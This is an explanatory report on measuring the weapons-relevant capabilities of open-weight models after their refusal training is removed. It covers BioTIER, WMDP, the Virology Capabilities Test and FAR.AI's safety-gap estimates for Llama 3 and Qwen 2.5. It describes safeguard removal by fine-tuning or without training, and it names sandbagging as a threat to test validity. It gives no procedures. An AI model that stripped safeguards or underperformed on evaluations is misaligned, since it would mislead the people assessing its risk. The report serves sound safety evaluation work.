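# Evaluating dangerous capabilities of open-weight models whose safety training has been removed

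## What is tested when a model's refusals are taken away

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numerical parameters set during training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. Before release, developers usually use refusal training to teach a model to decline harmful requests. That training leaves most of the model's knowledge intact, and someone who has the weights can undo it. Evaluators who want to estimate how much a model could help someone build a weapon therefore test versions that no longer refuse. They focus mostly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

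*Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warns that direct access to weights lets individuals remove protections such as content filters and blocklists. A company that sells access to a closed model avoids this by keeping the model on its own servers. It can also use classifiers to screen what users type and what the model returns, have staff look for patterns of misuse, and close accounts.

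*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers can't enforce filters, monitoring or rollbacks on a person who runs an open-weight model privately. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but it is a separate program and the user decides whether to run it. Prompts and answers never cross the developer's servers, so the developer can't monitor them. The developer also can't take the model back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI reverted to the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

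Any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves, where it is fragile. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models (trained them further on a fairly small set of examples) specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers have designed training methods that resist such tampering, but when independent teams attack the resulting models, the best withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues conclude that an attacker with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, though developers can hope to make the work onerous.

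### Refusal, capability and what further training adds

Safety figures for open-weight models measure three different things, which readers easily confuse: what a model does as released, what it can do once it no longer refuses, and what it could do after more training.

The compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, describes the model as released. The BioTIER benchmark measures this rate. SecureBio, a research organisation that works on preventing pandemics, introduced it in 2026 in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. SecureBio's experts wrote 542 prompts, of which 398 seek high-risk biological information that a model should not give the general public. The other 144 are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much. Graders look only at whether the model engaged with the request. A substantive answer counts as compliance even if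 it is completely wrong, so a BioTIER score does not measure competence.

Among the 52 models that SecureBio tested, the best open-weight one refused fewer than half of the 398 high-risk prompts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied an open-weight model in November, gives higher refusal rates for a few models: 77.1% for Muse Glimmer, 64.6% for Beam itself and 61.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The ten other open models in that comparison had rates of 35.9% or less. These rates matter for ordinary users of the released model but very little for someone prepared to alter it, because safeguard removal, meaning any change that makes a model stop refusing, eliminates most of those refusals.

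To find out what a model can do once it complies, evaluators need a helpful-only model, a version they have trained or altered to comply with all requests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for capability tests on a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals. Evaluators need such a version partly because a refusal can count the same as a mistake. Three of the biology tests in the Beam report, for example, give zero for anything other than the exact right answer. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the rest right, its score is (1 − *r*) × *a*. A model that refuses 40% of a test and answers 60% of the remainder correctly scores 36%, the same as a weaker model that never refuses and gets 36% right.

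SecureBio found that two closed models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests, yet did better on the questions they answered than a newer model that otherwise outperformed the rest. Excluding refused questions from the score only partly corrects for refusals, because the questions a model refuses are unlikely to be a random sample. Reflection AI cautions that corrected scores may rest on different questions for different models.

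Capability after further training is harder to determine, because a determined misuser can add knowledge and skill as well as remove refusals. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should match their methods to the access an adversary will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss before release and called it malicious fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a pre-release test of adversarial fine-tuning. Most technical reports for such models include no tampering tests, and researchers have not agreed on a standard procedure.

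The safety gap is the difference in estimated dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Its size depends on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A company can respond by changing the safeguards on a closed model, but not on a model whose weights are already published, so the choice among these three measurements matters more for open-weight models.

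### The kinds of test

Nearly all the tests are proxy evaluations, which are harmless exercises that require skills a dangerous task would also require. They vary widely in how closely they resemble the dangerous task.

Multiple-choice quizzes are the furthest from actual weapons work and the cheapest to run. A common one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose chemistry part has 408 questions with four options each. The questions cover knowledge that is close to weapons work or contributes to it, and the makers excluded whatever they thought too sensitive to publish. When Reflection AI ran it, the models did not write anything. The software took whichever letter from A to D a model gave the highest probability as its answer. Blind guessing yields 25%, and the open models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. Because the models write no reply, they have no opportunity to refuse,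 so the format gets around refusal training to some extent, but it measures little besides recognition.

Open questions remove the hints that answer options give. In World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of 96 questions, the model reads a research scenario and writes a free answer. Experts have prepared a reference explanation and a rubric listing what a correct answer must contain and which scientific errors to look for. In Reflection AI's version, three other language models mark each answer and the majority decides. SecureBio reports that a score of 14% is above the mean for biologists with doctorates; Beam scored 37.9%. With this format, the main concern is the quality of the marking rather than lucky guessing.

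The same material can be used in a multiple-choice or short-answer test. ProtocolQA presents published laboratory protocols with errors introduced and tests whether the model can identify which step to correct. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses it as a multiple-choice test. For *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI turned 108 of the questions into short-answer ones, which it considers harder and more realistic, and had 19 scientists with doctorates take the test for comparison.

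ProtocolQA is a protocol troubleshooting test, in which evaluators tell the model that an experiment has gone wrong and ask for the cause or the next step. They value this type of test because beginners get stuck when experiments fail, and because the fix often depends on tacit knowledge, which colleagues share but textbooks seldom include.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), described in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average, submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question under double-blind conditions. SecureBio then discarded every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322, including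 221 with an image. The test focuses on methods that could serve both medicine and misuse, and it omits a small part of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

Virologists, who served as the human baseline, averaged 22.1% on questions selected to match their declared specialities. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

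The experts' low score of 22.1% is probably due in part to the marking. In the format that SecureBio recommends, each question comes with four to ten statements, and a response counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible non-empty selections, or 15 for four statements and 1,023 for ten, so guessing rarely works. SecureBio gives a second explanation, which is that each answer key records a consensus among a few virologists. Individual specialists often miss that consensus, while language models reproduce it well because they were trained on writing from across the field. SecureBio also found some questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and the key may be wrong in those cases.

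Comparisons with "expert level" also need care because the human baseline varies between question sets. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* gives an average human score of 40% on a separate set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions, also from SecureBio. A model that scored 35% would be below that baseline but well above the expert score on the other set.

SecureBio issued a revised version of the VCT in July 2026 with 279 questions. Reflection AI tested models on the 107 that need no image, on which experts had scored 21.1%. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored 56.4%, and Beam scored 52%. These scores can't be compared directly with o3's 43.8% because the question sets differ, but open-weight models now clearly outscore human specialists on this kind of test. GLM-5.2 is also among the models that refused no more than 35.9% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts. It is slightly more capable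 than Beam on virology and far more compliant. Removing both models' safeguards eliminates the difference in compliance and leaves only the slight difference in capability.

The VCT does not measure how hazardous a model is. SecureBio points out that laboratories use all the techniques in the test every day for beneficial research. Using the results to judge misuse risk assumes that advice on a benign method and advice on a dangerous one draw on the same skill, which is plausible but not something the VCT tests.

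### Agents and people

Agentic tests come closer to real work. The model gets a goal and software tools, and it looks at the result of each step before choosing the next. SecureBio's ABC-Bench includes an agentic DNA-design task. Reflection AI gave each model ten targets, with up to 800 messages and two and a half hours per attempt. Four automated checks determined whether a design passed. Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts (82.1%) and solved every target at least once in three tries.

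The gap between the average attempt and the best one can be much wider. On another ABC-Bench task, which concerns how DNA suppliers screen orders, Beam averaged 27.9% across all attempts and 51.6% when only the best of three counted. The higher score better indicates what a patient misuser could achieve, but only if they can tell which attempt succeeded, and a novice often could not. Nobody ordered or made any DNA in these tests, and ten targets is a small sample.

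Human trials compare people who use a model with people who use a different model or none. They are the only format that directly measures uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of success. They are slow and often small; Reflection AI's had 20 participants.

### Four weapons fields, unevenly covered

The public tests cover biology far more than chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Beam report has four knowledge tests, two agentic tasks, a refusal benchmark and a human trial for biological weapons. For chemical weapons, it has the WMDP quiz and a reference to an outside assessment. Its risk categories do not include radiological or nuclear weapons. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers 18 open and closed models, tests troubleshooting and hazardous knowledge in biology but only hazardous knowledge in chemistry,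 and has no radiological or nuclear test. SecureBio lists the chemical, radiological and nuclear fields as future additions to BioTIER.

The *Preparedness Framework* gives biological tests priority over chemical ones because biological threats could do more harm. OpenAI builds safeguards against both, but it uses the biological results as the indicator for a single combined category, so a finding about a model's "biological and chemical" capability may rest on biology alone. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but it does not establish that skill in virology correlates with skill in chemistry, and outsiders have little means of checking because there are so few public chemistry tests.

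Nuclear weapons are a different case because, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The framework also cites physical barriers such as access to fissile material. Secrecy explains less about radiological weapons. OpenAI says it prioritizes nuclear research over radiological research because it expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe.

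Judging by the public documents, most developers seem to have no capability test to report in these two fields. Some may have results that they withhold, and OpenAI promises to share summaries of its research only where feasible. OpenAI does check that its models refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, but that check is irrelevant to a model whose refusals have been removed.

### When a score counts as dangerous

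Developers use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions. Each threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do before stricter precautions apply. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which excludes complete laypeople. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before the first widely used chatbots. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

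No single score corresponds to "High". OpenAI sets indicative scores for its automated tests in advance, and an internal advisory group then weighs the results with other evidence, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The company acknowledges in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not prove it has. In its *ChatGPT agent* safety report, OpenAI treated the product as "High" in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm. Similarly, Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of its 18 models had passed its "yellow line", an early-warning level, for biological and chemical risk.

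*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the "High" threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. This is a good objection, because two evaluators could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model is "High". The wording may change soon. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI has begun to replace the framework for reasons related to cyber capability.

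If a closed model reaches "High", OpenAI must put strong safeguards in place before deploying it. OpenAI cannot rely on such safeguards for an open-weight model, so the decision to release it depends on the model's capability itself or on how it compares with what is already available.

Absolute risk is the danger that a model poses by itself. Marginal risk is the danger that its release adds to that from models people can already obtain. "High" is an absolute standard because its baseline was fixed in 2021 and does not change as later models are released. Reflection AI uses a marginal standard. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, which it defines as no material expansion of the threat relative to comparable open-weight models.

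Comparing a model with people can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing it with other models. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists. All 13 open models in the Beam report scored between 48.3% and 61%, and Beam came first. Its score shows a striking level of knowledge compared with people, but is one percentage point higher than that of the model in fifth place.

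The argument for judging a model by the risk it adds to existing models is that withholding it achieves little when people can already download an equivalent. SecureBio makes a related point about closed models, which it estimates are only about four months ahead of open ones. It argues that even their most robust safeguards provide little practical security if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. The weakness of judging by added risk is that the baseline rises with each release, so individually negligible increases can add up to a large one. The older and newer models also have to be tested under the same conditions. If refusals lower the older model's score and the newer model has had its safeguards removed, the added risk will look larger than it is, and in the reverse case it will look smaller.

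OpenAI's framework allows marginal reasoning under certain conditions. If another developer releases a "High" system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, OpenAI announces the change, and it stays more protective than the other developer. Across the field, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

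### Threats to validity

Several things can make a test misleading when a model's safeguards have been removed. The removal can damage the model and lower its scores, and any remaining refusals lower them further. Scores are also too low when testers fail to draw out the model's full ability, or when the model deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging. Scores may be too high because the model was trained on published test questions, or because an automated grader accepted fluent but wrong answers. Tests also become less useful as models improve. SecureBio reports that frontier models have surpassed its human-expert baselines, and a test on which every model beats the experts can no longer show at what level of ability a model becomes dangerous. Even an accurate score on a proxy test doesn't show how much of the ability would carry over to a real laboratory.

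## Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5: measuring the gap between a safeguarded and a stripped model

The simplest full comparison of models before and after safeguard removal comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They compared two kinds of safeguard removal, one that trains the model further and one that needs no training. Before and after removal, they measured each model's knowledge, rate of compliance with harmful requests and quality of answers.

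Dombrowski and colleagues measured this gap partly because developers had published so little about their own safety testing. Meta reported that it had assessed CBRN risks for its Llama models but gave no methods or results. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen 2.5 covered requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model. As far as the researchers could tell, none of these companies had tested a version with the safeguards removed.

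### The three measures

Ideally, evaluators would ask a model realistic weapons questions and have experts check the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no benchmark that does this, and they thought publishing one could be a security risk. They therefore measured knowledge and willingness separately, using different questions for each.

They tested knowledge with the WMDP quiz, which Li, Pan and colleagues spent more than $200,000 developing (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). Academics and consultants first worked out how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote questions about the knowledge that attacker would need. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The original release had 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The quiz's main purpose was to help researchers develop "unlearning" methods, which try to delete hazardous knowledge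 from a model and succeed if the model's score falls.

FAR.AI built its own set of requests to measure compliance because existing sets concentrate on ordinary crime. A language model generated open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and a safety classifier filtered out those it classified as harmless. That left 283 questions on biology, 312 on chemistry and 516 on cybersecurity. A second language model classified each response as compliance or refusal. FAR.AI deliberately left out an answer key, so the compliance rate measures how often a model attempts an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

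The third measure tested whether removing the safety training had damaged the model's ability to write a good reply. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the quality of the model's answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

### Reading answers from probabilities

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. Likelihood-based scoring, which Reflection AI also used for its chemistry quiz, takes the most probable of the four option letters as the answer, without having the model generate text.

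Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to the opening word of a refusal, 5% to B and 1% to each of the other answer letters. If it wrote a reply, it would almost certainly refuse, and the grader would mark it wrong. Likelihood-based scoring compares only the answer letters, so it records B. The model therefore gets credit for a correct answer it would have refused to give, which is what evaluators want if they suspect that someone will remove the refusals.

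On WMDP this is mostly a precaution, because the questions are benign and models seldom refuse them. Meta ran the biology and chemistry parts on four models for its *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other three models refused none.

The results show that refusal training had not changed what the models knew. The largest Llama scored 85% on WMDP's biology questions both before and after the training was removed, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73% both times. Refusal evidently has an internal basis at least partly separate from a model's knowledge.

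Likelihood-based scoring prevents refusals from lowering a model's result, but it also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers. This drawback has grown since 2025 because many newer models depend on such reasoning, and the method can understate their knowledge.

### The estimate

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two scores to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities", by which they mean a model's ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. If *a* is knowledge accuracy and *c* is the compliance rate, the estimate is *a* × *c*. The safety gap is the estimate after removal minus the estimate before:

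gap = (*a* × *c*) after − (*a* × *c*) before

In the summary of the Llama results, the original models typically comply with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests and the altered ones with up to 95%. The largest Llama's compliance with biology requests rose from 3% to 80% after its safety training was removed. Multiplying these rates by its accuracy of about 85% gives estimates of 0.03 and 0.68, a gap of 0.65. The 95% is from a different model, so multiplying it by the largest Llama's accuracy would overstate the estimate, at about 0.81.

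The table below gives the estimate for all eleven models, calculated from the published biology scores. It covers removal by training, using the same variant as the study's main graph, because training was the only removal method FAR.AI managed to carry out well on the largest Llama.

| Model | Knowledge, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Estimate, before → after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
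| Llama 3.2, 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 83% → 82% | 39% → 81% | 0.32 → 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
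| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 |

The study's main conclusion is that the gap widens as models get larger. This holds for the smallest and largest models in each family, but the increase is not steady. Llama 3.1 70B has about the same gap as a model one-seventieth its size, because Meta's version already complied with 39% of the requests. FAR.AI reported this model's scores but left it out of the graphs, saying it overlapped with Llama 3.3 70B.

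The estimate after removal is a better guide than the gap to the capability a misuser would have. It also rises more consistently with model size, though not in every case. The gap depends partly on how well the original model refused, so a developer can narrow it by doing less refusal training. A model released with no refusals would have a gap of zero, yet anyone who downloaded it would have its full capability. Qwen 2.5 1.5B comes close to this, with a gap of only 0.03, because it complied with three-quarters of the requests as released.

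Greater knowledge also explains only part of the rise in estimated danger from the smallest to the largest Llama once safety training is removed. Accuracy increased by a factor of about 1.5 and compliance after removal by a factor of about 1.4, so nearly half of the rise comes from removal working better on the larger model. A more persistent attacker might get the small model to comply just as often.

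The removal method can matter more than the size of the model. With its safeguards removed without further training, the 8B Llama complied with 98% of biology requests, which gives an estimate of 0.73. The estimate for the 405B model, whose safeguards were removed by further training, is lower, at 0.68. That figure is best treated as a minimum, because the larger model never complied as fully as the smaller one in the study.

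### Guessing and shortcuts

Because blind guessing scores 25%, a model that knows nothing but complies with every request would have an estimate of 0.25. The usual correction rescales the score so that guessing counts as zero:

corrected accuracy = (*a* − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25)

Correcting for guessing lowers the largest Llama's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.80 and its estimate after removal from 0.68 to 0.64. For the smallest Llama, accuracy drops from 0.57 to 0.43 and the estimate from 0.33 to 0.25. The correction makes every model look less capable but increases the relative difference between small and large ones.

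But chance is probably too low a baseline. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They also gave three models the options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models FAR.AI tested, picked the correct option 54.67% of the time, and the other two scored just over 50%. Llama 3.3 can't simply have memorised the questions, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out the following March.

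Llama 3.3 70B scored 82% in FAR.AI's test, where it could see the questions. That is about 27 points above the 54.67% it scored from the answer options alone, although the two teams did not use identical prompts. Some of the 54.67% may reflect real knowledge, since a model can sometimes recognise that only one of four statements is true. But the smallest Llama's 57% looks much less impressive when a larger model can score almost as high without reading the question.

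All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed these to make a harder set of 868. A model they had trained scored 73.33% on the removed questions and 43.2% on the rest. FAR.AI used the full quiz, so its absolute scores almost certainly overstate the models' knowledge. The comparison of each model with its altered version is less affected, because both versions could use the same shortcuts.

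Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, tested a commercial model that chooses between options and cannot write text. It scored 85.2% on WMDP's biology questions, within a point of the largest Llama. This is another reason for caution, because it shows that a model can score this high without being able to explain a method to someone.

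They also tried each question with its options in four different orders. Overall accuracy varied by only 1.3 points, but the model's answer changed on 10.6% of the biology questions and 37.4% of the cybersecurity ones. When they repeated an identical prompt four times, those figures were 2.4% and 9.2%, so most of the instability came from the order. This is one unusual model, and the Llama and Qwen models may be steadier, but the result shows that overall accuracy can stay stable while many individual answers change.

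### Benign knowledge, harmful requests

The estimate is meant to represent the share of harmful requests that a model would answer correctly. By the rules of probability, that share is

P(complies and is correct) = P(complies) × P(correct, given that it complies)

FAR.AI measured the first term on the right. For the second, it substituted the model's accuracy on benign multiple-choice questions, which are separate from the harmful requests. The product is exact only if the model would do equally well on the harmful requests it agrees to answer.

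This estimate could be wrong if compliance and accuracy are related. A model might refuse most often on the topics where it is most accurate, or comply mainly with vague requests that are easy to answer. This hardly matters for the largest Llama. If it would answer 85% of a set of requests correctly and complies with 80% of them, the overlap must be between 65% and 80% of the set, however the two are related. The product, 68%, is near the bottom of that range. For the smallest Llama, the rates are 57% and 58% and the possible range is 15% to 57%, so its estimate of 33% depends heavily on the assumption that compliance and accuracy are independent.

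Those limits hold only if accuracy on benign questions carries over to harmful ones, and there is some evidence that it does. While building WMDP, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. They tested two models on this private set, before and after unlearning, and each time the scores were similar to those on the public questions. That supports using benign questions as a stand-in, but they tested only two models, and the private questions were also multiple choice. A model that can pick the right option may not be able to write the answer without seeing the options, let alone write a complete set of correct instructions.

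Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at benign ones. Their two accounts of the work also disagree about where the harmful requests came from. The paper describes generating them from a list of topics, while *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), FAR.AI's online summary, describes rewording WMDP biology questions that a classifier had marked as dangerous. If the summary is right, the two measures cover much the same topics in biology, which would make multiplying them more defensible, but if the paper is right, nobody has checked how far the topics overlap.

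The estimate also gives every correct answer equal weight, even though a weapons project is a sequence of steps and one serious mistake can stop it. The estimate can help rank models tested in the same way, but it does not measure how much harm they could do. An estimate of 0.68 does not mean that a model offers a 68% chance of success, or that it is twice as dangerous as a model with an estimate of 0.34.

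### Damage that multiple choice missed

Removing the safeguards by training made the models' answers worse. Dombrowski and colleagues put the usual loss at 10 to 30 percentage points on the trivia questions, with smaller losses in larger models. In the training variant used for the table above, the 8B Llama dropped from 93% to 70% and the 1B Llama from 80% to 58%. The largest Llama dropped from 97% to 92%, though with only 100 questions, that difference could be partly chance. When the safeguards were removed without training, every Llama stayed within two points of its original score.

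The knowledge scores did not reflect this decline. The 8B Llama lost 23 points of answer quality while its WMDP score stayed at 73%. Likelihood-based scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to four letters, and these can stay in the right order even when the model has become much worse at composing a reply. Because the model doesn't have to write an answer, refusals don't distort the score, but the test also can't detect damage to the model's writing.

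The quality of a model's written answers matters to anyone seeking help from it, but FAR.AI's formula leaves quality out. A damaged model and an intact one with the same knowledge and compliance therefore get the same estimate. For the 8B Llama whose safeguards were removed by training, the estimate of 0.53 probably overstates how much help that version could give. It could also understate what the original model's weights make possible, because removing the safeguards without training raised compliance further and left quality almost unchanged.

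An evaluator who tests only a damaged version may therefore conclude that a model is less capable than it is. A simple way to catch this problem is to compare the quality of answers to harmless questions before and after removal, since refusals shouldn't affect the results. FAR.AI's version of this check is limited because it uses trivia questions, which call for short answers, and because its rating is independent of truthfulness, according to the online summary. A model could pass and still have become worse at long technical explanations. If a model fails, though, evaluators have good reason to distrust low scores on any other test that requires it to write.

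### The models and the benchmark in 2026

Both model families date from 2024 and are now well behind the best open models. Reflection AI's November 2026 comparison of 13 open-weight models includes neither. The absolute scores in FAR.AI's study therefore describe an older generation. Its method still applies, but the low starting compliance of most Llama models is no longer typical. As released, most of the 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison refused only a minority of BioTIER's high-risk prompts. Those prompts differ from FAR.AI's, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but models that refuse so little would tend to have small safety gaps however capable they were.

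WMDP's biology section no longer distinguishes between strong models. In early 2024, Li and colleagues tested models with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, which scored 65.5% and 76.3%. The largest Llama's 85% is within the margin of error of the scores that Meta later reported for Llama 4 Maverick (86.4%) and gpt-oss-120b (86.3%). In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025), Ho and Berg already described WMDP as largely saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to show further progress. They compared many of its questions to a science quiz and considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about real risk.

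Li and colleagues expected the quiz to be more informative when a model scores low. A low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high-scoring one may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. Ho and Berg reach the same view of such benchmarks in general. Strong models now routinely score above 80% in biology, so the quiz seldom produces the low scores that would be informative. It is still useful for its original purpose of checking whether an attempt to remove knowledge has worked.

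Developers still use WMDP. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on it next to one on the Virology Capabilities Test. Reflection AI used harder tests in biology but kept WMDP for chemistry.

The chemistry scores are hard to interpret. In FAR.AI's test, the original Llama 3.1 405B scored 73% and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 64%. In Reflection AI's later test, Beam scored 62.4% and the best model, GLM-5.3, scored 78.2%. Both teams scored answers using the probabilities the models assigned to them, though their prompts may have differed. Beam is unlikely to know less chemistry than a 2024 Qwen model, since it outscores expert biologists on several much harder tests. This scoring method may lower Beam's result because it gives the model no chance to reason. If so, even a modest score on this quiz is less reassuring than Li and colleagues supposed.

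## Leftover refusals and what interpretability research says about them

Removing a model's safeguards seldom eliminates every refusal. After FAR.AI retrained the largest Llama to comply, the model still refused about a fifth of the biology requests. These refusals lower a capability score if the evaluation counts them as mistakes.

Suppose a model could solve 70 of 100 tasks but refuses a random 20 of the 100. It solves 70% of the other 80 and scores 56. Dividing the 56 correct answers by the 80 attempts recovers the true figure of 70%.

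That correction works only because the refusals in this example are random. The model's real ability is 70% in every case, but its corrected score depends on which tasks it refuses. If it refuses the 20 hardest tasks, of which it could have solved only 4, it solves 66 of the remaining 80 and its corrected score is 82.5%. If it refuses the 20 most hazardous tasks and could have solved all of them, it solves 50 of the remaining 80 and its corrected score is 62.5%.

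Evaluators who don't know which case they are in can still give a range by counting every refused task as a failure for the lower bound and as a success for the upper bound. For the model that scored 56 with 20 refusals, the range is 56% to 76%. The width of the range equals the refusal rate, so a rate of 2% hardly matters, while a rate of 20% can determine whether a model appears to outscore human experts.

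Refusals do cluster in practice. All 3,696 refusals in *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, came from four Claude models, and some kinds of items drew more than others. *GlobeBench* counts refusals as failures, which makes sense for this test because a simulator that doesn't respond is useless.

Evaluators sometimes can't tell how many refusals they have. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, includes 200 open-ended questions on chemistry and biology. It doesn't retry questions that get an empty response, so up to 23% of a model's answers are missing, and the number scored ranges from 154 to 200. An empty response could be a refusal or a technical fault.

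There is some evidence that refused questions are no harder than the rest. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) rewrote the multiple-choice WMDP benchmark as open questions and put each one to two released models several times. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10% of the time and Qwen3 8B about 1%. When the same questions came with answer options, the models almost never refused. They also chose the right option about as often on questions they had refused in open form as on questions they had never refused.

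Evaluators could run the same check on their own tests by adding answer options to the questions a model refuses. The result is limited because both models are small and still had their safeguards, and because picking an option is easier than writing an answer. WMDP also omits the most sensitive questions, where clustering would matter most.

### Vague and diluted answers

A model can comply without helping much. Suppose the model in the example refuses nothing, but leaves a crucial step out of 10 of the 70 answers it could have given correctly. It scores 60 with a compliance rate of 100%, so correcting for refusals doesn't change its score.

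*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses a language model to sort responses to harmless requests into four categories: full refusals, partial refusals, compliant but unhelpful answers, and compliant and helpful ones. On a weapons test, a "compliant but unhelpful" answer would be hard to interpret, because the model could be withholding information or could lack it. Reflection AI uses a broader category, reporting that Beam "refuses or pivots" on 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure doesn't show how often the model refused outright and how often it steered the conversation elsewhere.

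Another approach is to grade how much help an answer gives. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) used StrongREJECT, a grader that scores each response from 0 to 1 based on whether it refuses and how specific and convincing it is, so vague answers score low. But a convincing answer can still be wrong, so evaluators would need to check accuracy separately.

Even plain refusals are hard to count precisely. Epifantsev and colleagues searched open-ended responses for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which misses polite evasions. AI judges can recognise more kinds of refusal but make their own mistakes. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a study of refusals in different languages, compared its AI judge with human graders on 600 examples. They agreed on 92.5%. When they disagreed, the judge more often mistook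 an answer for a refusal than the reverse. That is accurate enough to show that a model refuses half of all requests, but not that an altered model refuses only 2%.

### How models represent refusal

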